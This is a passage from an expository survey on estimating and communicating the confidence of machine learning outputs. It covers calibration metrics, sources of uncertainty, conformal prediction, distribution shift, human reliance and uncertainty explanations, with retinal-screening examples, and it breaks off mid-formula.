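# Communicating the confidence of machine learning outputs: how explanation, interpretability and human-system interaction bear on it

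## Four research problems behind one uncertain answer

A machine learning model is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Such models read medical images, forecast the weather, translate documents and answer questions, and all of them are sometimes wrong. A model's confidence is its estimate, as a number or in words, of the chance that a particular output is correct. Communicating confidence requires a sound estimate and a person who understands it and acts on it sensibly.

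*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of a model that predicts from a scan of a patient's eye whether the retina is diseased. Suppose that for one patient the output is "diseased, 80%". Researchers can ask whether the 80% is right, why the model gave this answer for this eye, how the model works, and what the doctor will do with the result.

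Each question has its own field of research. Uncertainty quantification covers methods for estimating how likely a model's output is to be wrong. An explanation is information a person receives about why a model produced a particular output. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model works, and the term also refers to research on increasing it. Human-system interaction concerns how a system presents its outputs and how people read, check, accept or override them.

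*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that involves all four problems. It was built to detect early diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. Its network cuts a photograph of the retina into small overlapping patches, scores each patch for evidence of disease, and averages the scores to arrive at a probability, which is the system's confidence. The explanation is a set of up to twelve boxes around the patches with the most evidence. Since the average of the patch scores determines the answer, a doctor can see which parts of the picture produced it. The model is interpretable to that extent, although a deep network still scores each patch. The team then gave the system to six ophthalmologists and recorded what they did.

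### Explanation and interpretability

A person can get an explanation from a model that nobody understands. For comparison, Djoumessi and colleagues trained a standard network on the same task and used a common technique, guided backpropagation, to compute after the fact which regions of the image had influenced its answer. Damage marked by ophthalmologists appeared in 94% of the boxes from their own network and 66% of those from the standard network. The comparison favours the interpretable design, but a box can point the doctor to damaged tissue without showing that the model relied on it.

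Authors do not agree on how to use "interpretability" and "explainability". Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some separate the two terms while others use them interchangeably, often following the habits of their discipline. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), which combines interviews with a literature review, finds that even writers who distinguish the terms do so in different ways. An earlier brief in the CSET series uses both words for the same subject. In what follows, "interpretability" means understanding how the model works, and "explanation" means the reasons a person receives for one output. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) divides the terms in much the same way.

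### Is the 80% right?

No single patient can settle this, because the patient either has the disease or does not. The test needs many cases. Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency: of the outputs to which a model gives 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put the condition formally as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

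where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the true answer and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. With a limited number of cases researchers can only approximate this. They sort the outputs into bins of similar confidence and, in each bin, compare the average confidence with the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of these gaps, in which larger bins count for more:

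$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is a bin, $|B_m|$ is the number of outputs in it, and $n$ is the total number of outputs. For example, a model might give 90% confidence to 100 outputs and get 80 right, and give 60% confidence to another 100 and get 60 right. The gap is 0.10 in the first bin and zero in the second. Each bin holds half the outputs, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

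This model is right 140 times out of 200, or 70% of the time. A second model with the same accuracy that attaches 70% confidence to every output would be perfectly calibrated, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note of such a case in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. But its confidence would not help identify the 30% of answers that are wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise notes that a language model can bring its ECE to zero by always giving a confidence equal to its overall accuracy.

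The second model lacks discrimination, the ability of confidence to separate correct outputs from incorrect ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn correct output has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first model has 140 × 60 = 8,400 such pairs. The correct output has higher confidence in 3,200 of them and the same confidence in 4,000. Counting each tie as half a win gives 5,200 out of 8,400, or an AUROC of 0.62. The second model's AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

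| Confidence the model gives | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on half its outputs, 60% on the rest | 70% | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.205 |
| 70% on every output | 70% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 |

The last column is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where the result is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower scores are better. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and here it is slightly better for the first model, even though that model has the worse ECE. A doctor with time to recheck only half the outputs would also favour the first model, because its 60% group contains 40 of its 60 mistakes, whereas a random half of the second model's outputs would contain about 30.

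Calibration still matters because people act on the number. Rudner and Toner compare an eye scan with a 0.1% chance of disease and one with a 30% chance. The model would classify both eyes as healthy, but a doctor would probably order further tests only for the second patient. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give an example from ovarian surgery. If extensive surgery does nine times as much good when a tumour is malignant as it does harm when the tumour is benign, a surgeon should operate whenever 9*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of cancer. This puts the threshold at 10%. Dividing all of the model's probabilities by 100 would not change its AUROC, because the patients would stay in the same order, but even the women at highest risk would fall below the threshold.

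AUROC has a second use in medical papers. Van Calster and colleagues, like most medical researchers, use it to measure how well a model's probabilities separate patients with the disease from patients without it, which is a different task from separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones. A model can do well on this medical measure and still be poorly calibrated, as *Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) shows. It tested several models and methods of uncertainty quantification on more than 242,000 retinal photographs. One general-purpose image model separated eyes with and without macular degeneration well (AUROC 0.911) but was poorly calibrated (ECE 0.257). On diabetic retinopathy, the same model separated patients less well (AUROC 0.792) but was far better calibrated (ECE 0.045).

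Jebeli and colleagues also measured what share of the photographs a model could handle alone if it passed the least certain ones to a doctor and at most 5% of its remaining answers could be wrong. For diabetic retinopathy, no combination of model and method got above 6%, even with good calibration, so a clinic with that standard would still need doctors to read nearly every image. For macular degeneration, averaging the model's predictions over 20 slightly altered copies of each photograph raised the share from 4.7% to 57.3%. With a different model, pretrained on retinal images, averaging raised the share from 0.3% to 39.3% even though it made the model worse at separating diseased from healthy eyes (AUROC fell from 0.883 to 0.810). AUROC for disease is therefore a poor guide to which individual answers a clinic can leave unchecked.

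Poor calibration in neural networks, the layered models behind most current machine learning, is an old finding. In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared a small network of an older design, whose average confidence closely matched its accuracy, with a 110-layer network that was more accurate but much too confident. Language models have since complicated the problem because their confidence comes in more than one form. A developer can compute it from the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive piece of text, or from the model's internal activity. A user usually sees only stated confidence, which the model writes in its answer, such as "I am 80% sure". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that one form can be well calibrated while another is not. They also checked the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and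 found no measure of calibration in any of them, although OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had included one several years earlier.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

A model can assign the same 50% probability to two eye photographs for different reasons. In the first, a cloudy lens has blurred the image, and the visible signs fit either diagnosis. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance or ambiguity in the case itself and would remain even with more training data. The second photograph is sharp but shows a form of the disease that was rare in the training data. The uncertainty here is epistemic, meaning that it comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could reduce it. The first patient therefore needs another kind of examination, while the second case calls for more training examples.

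A common way to tell aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is to train several versions of a model and see whether they disagree. Jebeli and colleagues do this using entropy, a measure of how evenly a prediction spreads over the possible answers. It is one bit for a 50–50 prediction and zero for a certain one. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty. The average of the versions' separate entropies counts as aleatoric, and the rest counts as epistemic. If four versions each give a 50% chance of disease, the doctor sees 50%, and the total uncertainty is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If two versions are certain of disease and two are certain of health, the doctor still sees 50% and the total is still one bit, but all of it is epistemic.

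The distinction is useful but somewhat unstable. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that people can reduce even the supposedly irreducible (aleatoric) kind by measuring something new, as a second type of scan would do for the patient with the cloudy lens. Definitions of epistemic uncertainty also conflict. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, supposes that the data have ruled out all but two models, which are certain of opposite answers. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between models, but close to zero if it means the number of models that remain possible. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes replacing the whole scheme, which became popular in machine learning after a few papers in 2016 and 2017. Despite these disputes, the practical question for a doctor is still whether more information about this patient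 would help or the model needs more training.

Epistemic uncertainty is hardest to estimate when a model is used in conditions its developers did not foresee. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Rudner and Toner's examples are a self-driving car trained in San Francisco and then used in snow in Boston, and an eye-scan model moved to a hospital with different equipment. A model that is well calibrated in the laboratory can lose that calibration after such a shift, and nobody can list all the possible shifts in advance.

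In *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, Mardhani (2026) trained a classifier on a public collection of retinal photographs. It caught 98% of the patients who needed referral when tested on other images from that collection, but only 27% on a second collection. Its AUROC for disease fell from 0.97 to 0.58, and its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.22. The model's uncertainty gave little warning of its errors. It missed 616 patients in the second collection, and 519 of them were still among the images it kept after Mardhani set aside the most uncertain fifth for human review. The images in the second collection could be classified, since a simple classifier trained on them reached an AUROC of 0.87. This is a small study of one design, and other models generalize better. Djoumessi and colleagues tested theirs on ten outside collections, including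 both of Mardhani's, and its AUROC stayed above 0.9 on most of them, though they did not measure calibration there.

A standard classifier produces confidence scores by dividing 100% among its possible answers, and its developers trained it mainly to choose the right one. Rudner and Toner therefore see no particular reason why a score of 99.9% should be more reliable than one of 95%. Such a classifier also cannot answer "none of the above". If an insect lands on the page, a model that reads handwritten digits will still pick a digit. Developers cannot simply add the missing option, because they have no data that represent everything it would need to cover.

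Rudner and Toner sort the methods meant to do better into four families. Deterministic methods train a single model to give high uncertainty on examples from outside its normal data, so their reliability is limited by which examples the developers choose. Ensembles combine several models and measure uncertainty by how much their outputs differ, but all the models may make the same mistake. Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a range or set that contains the truth at a guaranteed rate, as long as there is no distribution shift. Bayesian inference assigns probabilities to a range of possible values for each of the network's internal parameters; the exact calculation is infeasible for modern networks, and the approximations researchers use instead lose its guarantee. The more laborious methods do not always perform better. In the benchmark by Jebeli and colleagues, the spread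 among five ensemble members identified errors less well than the model's plain confidence score in all nine combinations of disease and model. However, the five members shared most of one network, which limited how much their outputs could differ.

### What the doctor does with the answer

A well-calibrated confidence of 80% can still lead to a bad decision if the doctor ignores it or treats it as certainty. Trust calibration is the process by which a person's trust comes to match how reliable the system is, case by case. It is separate from model calibration, which is a property of the model's numbers. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) traces the idea to research on industrial automation, where designers wanted to help operators decide when to rely on their tools. Under the paper's definition, the system's trustworthiness must cause the trust, so a doctor who believes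 an accurate model because the software looks expensive does not have calibrated trust.

Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting output that is right. The psychologists Parasuraman and Riley called these misuse and disuse in 1997, and both terms are still used. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) classes overreliance as a behaviour and trust as a state of mind. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes the goal as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. This ability is hard to detect with a questionnaire, yet *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) finds that many experiments still ask people only how much they trust the system overall.

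A stricter standard is complementarity, which means that the person and the model together do better than either alone. The experiment by Djoumessi and colleagues shows how hard this is to establish. Six ophthalmologists graded sets of 60 difficult photographs, which the researchers had chosen so that the model was right on exactly 75%. The doctors were right on 61% without help, 76% when they saw the model's prediction and confidence, and 79% when they also saw the explanatory boxes. The model's help clearly improved the doctors' accuracy, but it is uncertain whether the combination beat the model alone, because the margin of error around the 79% runs from 74% to 83%, which includes the model's 75%.

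The boxes cut the average time per image from about 16 seconds to 12. On the images that the model got wrong, the doctors' accuracy did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring about overreliance, but there were only 15 such images in each set, and three of the six doctors had co-written the paper. The 2020 review *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes an older study which found that assistance made eye specialists less accurate on patients without the disease. In the newer experiment, accuracy on healthy eyes rose from 57% to 84% when doctors saw the prediction and confidence. Because they always saw the two together, the experiment cannot show what the confidence contributed.

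Rudner and Toner regard human-computer interaction as crucial to using uncertainty estimates. They write that operators need to be able to interpret an estimate and understand when and why it may be unreliable, and that someone must determine how much uncertainty operators are comfortable with. Interface design, data display and user training can all make a large difference to how useful the estimate is, and they cite studies of range displays in electric cars and predicted bus arrival times. They also warn that a model can report high confidence and be wrong because an input is unlike its training data. They discuss these issues in two paragraphs near the end of a brief that is mostly about estimation methods, and leave open whether the needs of users such as doctors should shape the estimate from the start or be considered only after it exists.

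Researchers have four views on where to begin. Some would start with a calibrated confidence estimate, because neither a good explanation nor a good interface can make up for a wrong number. Others would treat confidence and explanation together, because a doctor who sees only the 80% cannot judge when to doubt it. A third group would estimate confidence from the model's internal activity, which may contain signs of error that do not appear in the answer. A fourth would start with the decision the person has to make and ask which estimate or explanation, if any, would improve it.

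## The view that a calibrated confidence estimate comes first

The argument for starting with confidence is that explanations can leave out how reliable an output is. An output can be wrong even when it can be explained, and a list of the features that influenced it may not reveal that the training data contained few similar cases. Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, conclude that people who want transparent models should not rely on explanation alone. They treat an uncertainty estimate as a form of transparency in its own right because it directly addresses whether an output is likely to be wrong.

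Their programme has three steps: measure the uncertainty, communicate it and use it. Their running example is a tool that estimates the probability of breast cancer for doctors, patients and a board that reviews doctors' decisions across hospitals. Measurement has to come first because the other steps depend on it. They write that if the estimates are not calibrated, the tool gives its users false information.

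Bhatt and colleagues name three uses for uncertainty estimates. The first is fairness. Breast cancer is more common in older patients, so the training data may include few young ones, and high epistemic uncertainty about young patients would show developers which data to collect. The second is decision-making, where a doctor can rely on the tool when it is confident and look more closely when it is not. The third is calibrating trust rather than simply increasing it, though they describe the effect of uncertainty estimates on trust as a largely open question.

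### When a number is enough

Suppose that a wrong output costs a clinic 100 units and that a check costs 5 and always catches the mistake. If the model's confidence is *p*, accepting the output costs 100(1 − *p*) on average. The clinic should therefore accept without checking only when

$$100(1-p) < 5, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.95.$$

Applying this rule doesn't require knowing why the model gave its answer. A second clinic, whose checks cost 20, can use the same model with a threshold of 80%. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, that a person with no information beyond the model's can find the best action from the probability of each outcome, whatever losses each action could bring. The 10% threshold for ovarian surgery comes from the same reasoning.

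*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes putting such a threshold, *t*, into the instructions for a language model. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If *t* is 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points, so a model with a 90% chance of being right would average 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 points by answering, the same as for "I don't know". It should answer only when its chance is higher than 90%.

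These calculations fail if the confidence estimate is wrong. Suppose outputs marked 97% are right only 85% of the time. The first clinic accepts them, expecting to lose an average of 3 on each, but loses 15. Over 1,000 such outputs it loses 15,000, when checking them all would have cost 5,000. Underconfidence wastes money too. If outputs marked 90% are right 98% of the time, the clinic spends 5 on each check to avoid an average loss of 2.

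Some errors in a confidence estimate are harmless. If outputs marked 99% are right 96% of the time, the clinic should still accept them, because both figures are above its threshold. A model's overall calibration error is therefore only a rough guide to what its users will lose. Hullman and colleagues note that expected calibration error (ECE) gives only a loose upper limit on the loss from trusting a miscalibrated model.

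Developers can often correct miscalibration after training. A network produces a raw score for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities. In temperature scaling, a method from Guo and colleagues' 2017 paper, the developer divides all the raw scores by one constant, chosen so that the probabilities fit a set of held-out cases. This changes the probabilities but not the model's answers. In a task with two possible answers, for example, a constant of 2 turns 97% into 85% and 80% into 67%.

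### Sets with a guarantee

Temperature scaling doesn't guarantee how good the corrected probabilities will be, whereas conformal prediction offers a guarantee, though about a set of answers rather than a single probability. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the most widely used version, split conformal prediction, which needs a trained model and some held-out cases with known answers. Suppose an eye model chooses between healthy, diabetic retinopathy and macular degeneration, and a clinic with nine held-out patients wants sets that contain the right answer 80% of the time.

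1. Score each held-out patient as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so that a high score means a bad mistake. Say the nine scores, in order, are 0.02, 0.05, 0.07, 0.10, 0.16, 0.25, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.88.
2. Add one to the number of patients and multiply by the target: 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth-smallest score, 0.70, is the cut-off. (If the result is not a whole number, round it up.)
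3. For a new patient, return every label that would score 0.70 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 30%.

| New patient | Healthy | Diabetic retinopathy | Macular degeneration | Set returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 93% | 3% | retinopathy |
| B | 52% | 38% | 10% | healthy, retinopathy |
| C | 31% | 35% | 34% | all three |

The method works because of a simple fact about rankings. If a new patient comes from the same population as the nine, the new score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. It therefore has eight chances in ten of falling at or below the cut-off, and whenever it does, the set contains the right label. In general,

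$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1},$$

where $C(X)$ is the set for a new case $X$, $Y$ is the true label, $\alpha$ is the error rate the user chose and $n$ is the number of held-out cases. (The upper limit assumes that no two scores tie.) Nothing in the argument requires a good model. If the scores are random noise the guarantee still holds, but the sets become too large and arbitrary to be useful.

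The guarantee holds only on average over patients, so coverage can be much lower for some groups. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. If the sets always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B, coverage is still the promised 90%. Cotton (2026), in *Marginally Useful*, shows the same problem with numerical forecasts. A range of constant width that covers 90% of cases overall can cover nearly all the easy ones and far fewer than 90% of the hard ones. Cotton still considers the method often ideal when coverage itself is the goal, as in drawing up a shortlist.

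No method can guarantee coverage for every individual case without assumptions about the data, so researchers aim for something between that and coverage on average. A developer can require 90% coverage within each of several named groups, but this takes more data. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) adjusts the prediction sets using the classifier's confidence and the rank it gives to the true label, so that they cover both clear and doubtful cases. This adjustment is approximate, and a doctor still cannot read "90%" as the chance that the set in front of them contains the true label.

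The number of held-out cases also matters, because a clinic will usually calibrate once and then use the result on many patients. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, tested this on images of nine kinds of colon tissue with a coverage target of 90%. When they repeated the calibration with many different sets of 10 held-out images, 19% of the calibrations gave less than 85% coverage. With 200 images per set, this shortfall disappeared. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 cases, which typically puts coverage between 88% and 92%.

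*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance of the coverage as α(1 − α)/(*n* + 2). For the eye clinic with nine patients, the standard deviation is therefore 12 percentage points, so a true coverage of 68% instead of 80% would not be unusual.

### When the data change

Temperature scaling and conformal prediction both assume that new cases resemble the held-out ones. The most serious objection to putting confidence first is therefore that the estimate is least reliable on unfamiliar inputs, where people need it most. Mardhani's retinopathy classifier, for example, lost its calibration on a second collection of photographs. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) likewise reports that standard corrections fitted on held-out data fall short under distribution shift.

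Defenders of the view reply that better methods reduce the damage. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as new mammography scanners and retinal photographs taken in other places with other equipment. Models that started from a foundation model, a large network already trained on broad data, were better calibrated after a shift than models trained from scratch. Averaging the predictions of three models also helped.

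Another remedy was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the held-out data. With about one texture photograph for every ten ordinary images, plain temperature scaling did at least as well after a shift as a method designed for shifts, probably because images that fit none of the classes push the correction towards lower confidence everywhere. This would also explain why calibration on familiar data often got worse. The benefit did not extend to groups of models, for which Roschewitz and colleagues recommend calibrating each model without the textures and then averaging.

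In the benchmark by Jebeli and colleagues, an ensemble did poorly at identifying errors. This does not contradict the result on averaging from Roschewitz and colleagues, who combined separately trained models and tested whether the averaged probabilities were calibrated.

Hullman and colleagues describe two ways to adapt conformal prediction to shifted data. One uses knowledge of the shift to give some held-out cases more weight, but a clinic may not have that knowledge. The other adjusts the cut-off as errors come to light, which requires the true answers soon after the predictions, and a screening programme may wait months for those. The objection therefore stands in part, because a clinic that moves a model to new equipment needs freshly labelled cases to find out whether the 95% coverage still holds.

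### Language models

Developers of language models face this problem all the time, because users can ask about anything and no held-out set represents all their questions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence but were right 79% of the time. Like people, they were overconfident on hard material and underconfident on easy material.

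To vary difficulty precisely, Michael and colleagues asked the models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and a minimum age, and to state the chance that the guess was close enough. The true probabilities came from official life tables. When "close enough" meant within one year, the models put the chance at 34% on average, but it was actually below 10%. Over the whole test, models that reason at length before answering had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, against 0.150 for ordinary chat models.

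Newer models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 of them on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier score, 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for picking one of the four options at random and stating 25% confidence every time.

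The gap is much larger on work that nobody has done before. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. For the 87 that remained after an audit, its average estimate was 62%, but it resolved nine, or 10%. Letting the model choose probably widened the gap, since selecting problems with high estimates also selects many overestimates.

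The ranking was still useful. The model resolved 4 of the 17 problems in which its confidence was 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. Nine successes are too few for a precise estimate, and some of the problems shared a method of proof. Even so, a mathematician could reasonably use the numbers to choose which problem to try first, but not to decide whether a problem is worth a month of work.

Those who put confidence first can answer that training affects calibration. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites research that traces overconfidence to training that rewards models for good answers, and finds that training on worked examples tends to keep them calibrated. Developers can change what they reward, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a method by Damani and colleagues that trains a model to give a calibrated confidence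 with each answer. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model with only 4 billion parameters reached calibration comparable to that of frontier models.

Better confidence estimates do not guarantee that a model will make better decisions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for mistakes and found that the models' stated confidence stayed about as informative as before, but the models failed to abstain when they should have. Applying a simple rule to their stated confidence would have earned more points. This is a reason to let a person or a separate program apply the confidence threshold, although *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* instead trains the model to follow a threshold given in the prompt.

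### What the number leaves out

Critics also object that a number doesn't show why the model is uncertain or what to do about it. A doctor who sees 60% can't tell whether to retake a blurred photograph or call a specialist in rare diseases. Bhatt and colleagues respond by separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, since the two call for different remedies. They also point to CLUE, a method that identifies which features of an input make the model uncertain. But CLUE produces an explanation, so their response implies that the number needs some explanation alongside it.

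A calibrated number can also mislead a person who knows something the model does not. Suppose a model marks 900 eyes "healthy, 96%" and 864 of them, exactly 96%, are healthy. The doctor knows that 100 of the 900 belong to patients who have had diabetes for decades, and only 80 of those 100 are healthy. With the first clinic's costs, accepting the output for those 100 loses an average of 20 each, four times the cost of a check, even though the model is perfectly calibrated. Hullman and colleagues conclude that calibration makes a probability safe to follow only when the user has no relevant information of their own. They propose an estimate based on both the model's prediction and the person's, which is harder to build because someone has to record what the person thinks.

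Different people need different forms of the estimate. Bhatt and colleagues cite a survey in which 20% of American and German participants could not pick the largest risk out of 1%, 5% and 10%. Verbal estimates can also be misunderstood. Readers of a climate report took "very likely" to mean about 60%, when the intended meaning was more than 90%. A conformal set does not show which of its labels is the most probable.

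Bhatt and colleagues accept all this but assign it to the second step, communication. For example, a patient might see 10 coloured figures out of 100, while an engineer sees the full distribution. Another of their examples is harder to confine to that step. If a tool shows 95% ranges for the stage of a cancer, many healthy patients may fall within a range that includes early disease, and doctors may learn to ignore the tool. A narrower range covering the middle half of the probability might serve them better. Bhatt and colleagues also advise teams to study users' needs before building anything, so some work on the third step, use, has to come before the first.

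## The view that confidence and explanation belong together

An explanation can reveal a mistake that a confidence estimate would miss, and vice versa. Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020) therefore argue in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* that a system should give its users both. An explanation helps people understand what a model has learned and how it uses this to reach an answer, while an uncertainty estimate, especially of epistemic uncertainty, helps them understand what the model has not learned.

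Tomsett and colleagues consider military coalition operations, the subject of their research alliance. Someone who uses one system for months can learn where it goes wrong, but an analyst in a new coalition may have to use another country's software at short notice, on data unlike its training data, for decisions with serious consequences. The analyst has to judge each output as it arrives, which the researchers call rapid trust calibration.

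### The camouflage example

In their example, an analyst is assessing enemy activity in an area where a camera sends pictures to a neural network trained to distinguish types of enemy vehicle. The network classifies a vehicle, and the explanation indicates that the answer depended on the camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy paints the same patterns on different types of vehicle, which the network's developers may not have known. The analyst therefore suspects that this classification is wrong, and will be more careful with later ones.

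Another vehicle then appears with a new camouflage pattern that the analyst has not heard about. The training data contained nothing like it, so the network outputs high epistemic uncertainty, a sign that the analyst should not rely on the classification. An explanation alone could mislead the analyst, because it is computed from the internal features that the network extracts from the picture before classifying it. Training gave no meaning to this combination of features, so the explanation may be meaningless too.

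A confidence estimate might not have helped with the first vehicle. The picture contains nothing unfamiliar, so epistemic uncertainty could be low. If camouflage and vehicle type were correlated in the old pictures, a calibration test on those pictures would not have revealed the problem. The explanation is useful because the analyst knows a relevant fact that the model lacks, just as the doctor knows which patients have had diabetes for decades.

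Tomsett and colleagues describe the example as somewhat contrived. It assumes that the explanation correctly identifies the camouflage and that the uncertainty estimate rises when the pattern is new, and they acknowledge that neither is guaranteed. Some techniques for explaining neural networks fail basic sanity checks, and estimates of epistemic uncertainty are hard to validate because they depend heavily on assumptions that developers make before seeing data. They also found little research on explaining why a model is uncertain, and only one study of the uncertainty in explanations. New methods for both appeared the same year.

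### Explaining the uncertainty

When a model is uncertain, its prediction may depend on accidents of training, such as the random starting values. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, argue that explaining such a prediction would partly mean explaining those accidents. They would explain the uncertainty instead, so that a doctor can look more closely at the features that are unusual to the model. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) goes further and argues that developers should explain a prediction only after explaining its uncertainty.

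A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input for which the model would give a different output. CLUE (Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations) searches for the smallest realistic change that would make the model confident. If a handwritten digit could be a 4 or a 9, the change might be to close the loop at the top.

It is difficult to keep the change realistic. A program that alters pixels directly can lower the uncertainty by adding what looks like noise, and in a loan application it might suggest that the applicant should be −10 years old. CLUE avoids this with a second network, an autoencoder, which learns to compress inputs into short codes and to rebuild them from the codes. The search then has four steps:

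1. Compress the uncertain input $x_0$ into a code $z$.
2. Rebuild an input $x_z$ from the code, pass it to the model and measure the model's uncertainty.
3. Adjust the code to reduce the sum of that uncertainty and the distance from the original input:

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \mathcal{H}(y \mid x_z) + d(x_z, x_0)$$

4. Repeat until the sum stops falling, for at most 35 rounds. The explanation is the difference between the final input and the original.

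Antorán and colleagues compared CLUE with two other methods on five kinds of data. They generated artificial cases whose true uncertainty they could calculate, so a method could not do well just by exploiting weaknesses in the model. On images of digits, CLUE best balanced removing uncertainty with keeping the change small. On law-school records with only four features, a method that replaces selected features with typical values did better.

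They also tested CLUE on people. Participants saw one case the model was uncertain about and one it was certain about, then predicted whether it would be certain about a third. Four groups of ten graduate students in machine learning answered 18 questions each. They were right 82% of the time when CLUE had generated the certain case, 62% when other people had picked it, 62% when it was chosen at random, and 53% when it came from a simpler method based on linear approximation. CLUE evidently helped these students predict when the model would be uncertain. However, they did not have to decide whether to accept the model's answers, and they were not experts in the law-school and criminal-justice data used in the questions.

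Some of what a CLUE explanation highlights may come from the autoencoder. Antorán and colleagues found that a small autoencoder could not reproduce all the details of an image, so the explanation included changes unrelated to the model's uncertainty. Larger autoencoders reduced the problem. A single uncertain case can also have several equally good explanations, so the 2021 follow-up produces a varied set of them.

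In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023) divide the uncertainty among the input's features, without changing the input. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings according to what each player adds on average. Researchers normally use them to divide a model's prediction among the features, but this can overlook a feature that affects only the uncertainty. In one of their examples, a quantity has an average equal to *X* and a spread equal to *Z*. Since *Z* doesn't change the average, its ordinary Shapley value is zero, even though a 95% range can't be calculated without it.

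The method divides up entropy instead of the prediction. Suppose a diagnosis has an entropy of 1.0 bit when the model has neither of two test results, A and B. The entropy is 0.9 bits with A alone, 0.6 with B alone and 0.4 with both. How much each result contributes depends on which comes first, so the method averages over both orders.

| Order | Reduction credited to A | Reduction credited to B |
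|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |
| B, then A | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The two credits add up to 0.6 bits, the whole reduction from 1.0 to 0.4. For any number of features *d*, the credit for feature *j* is

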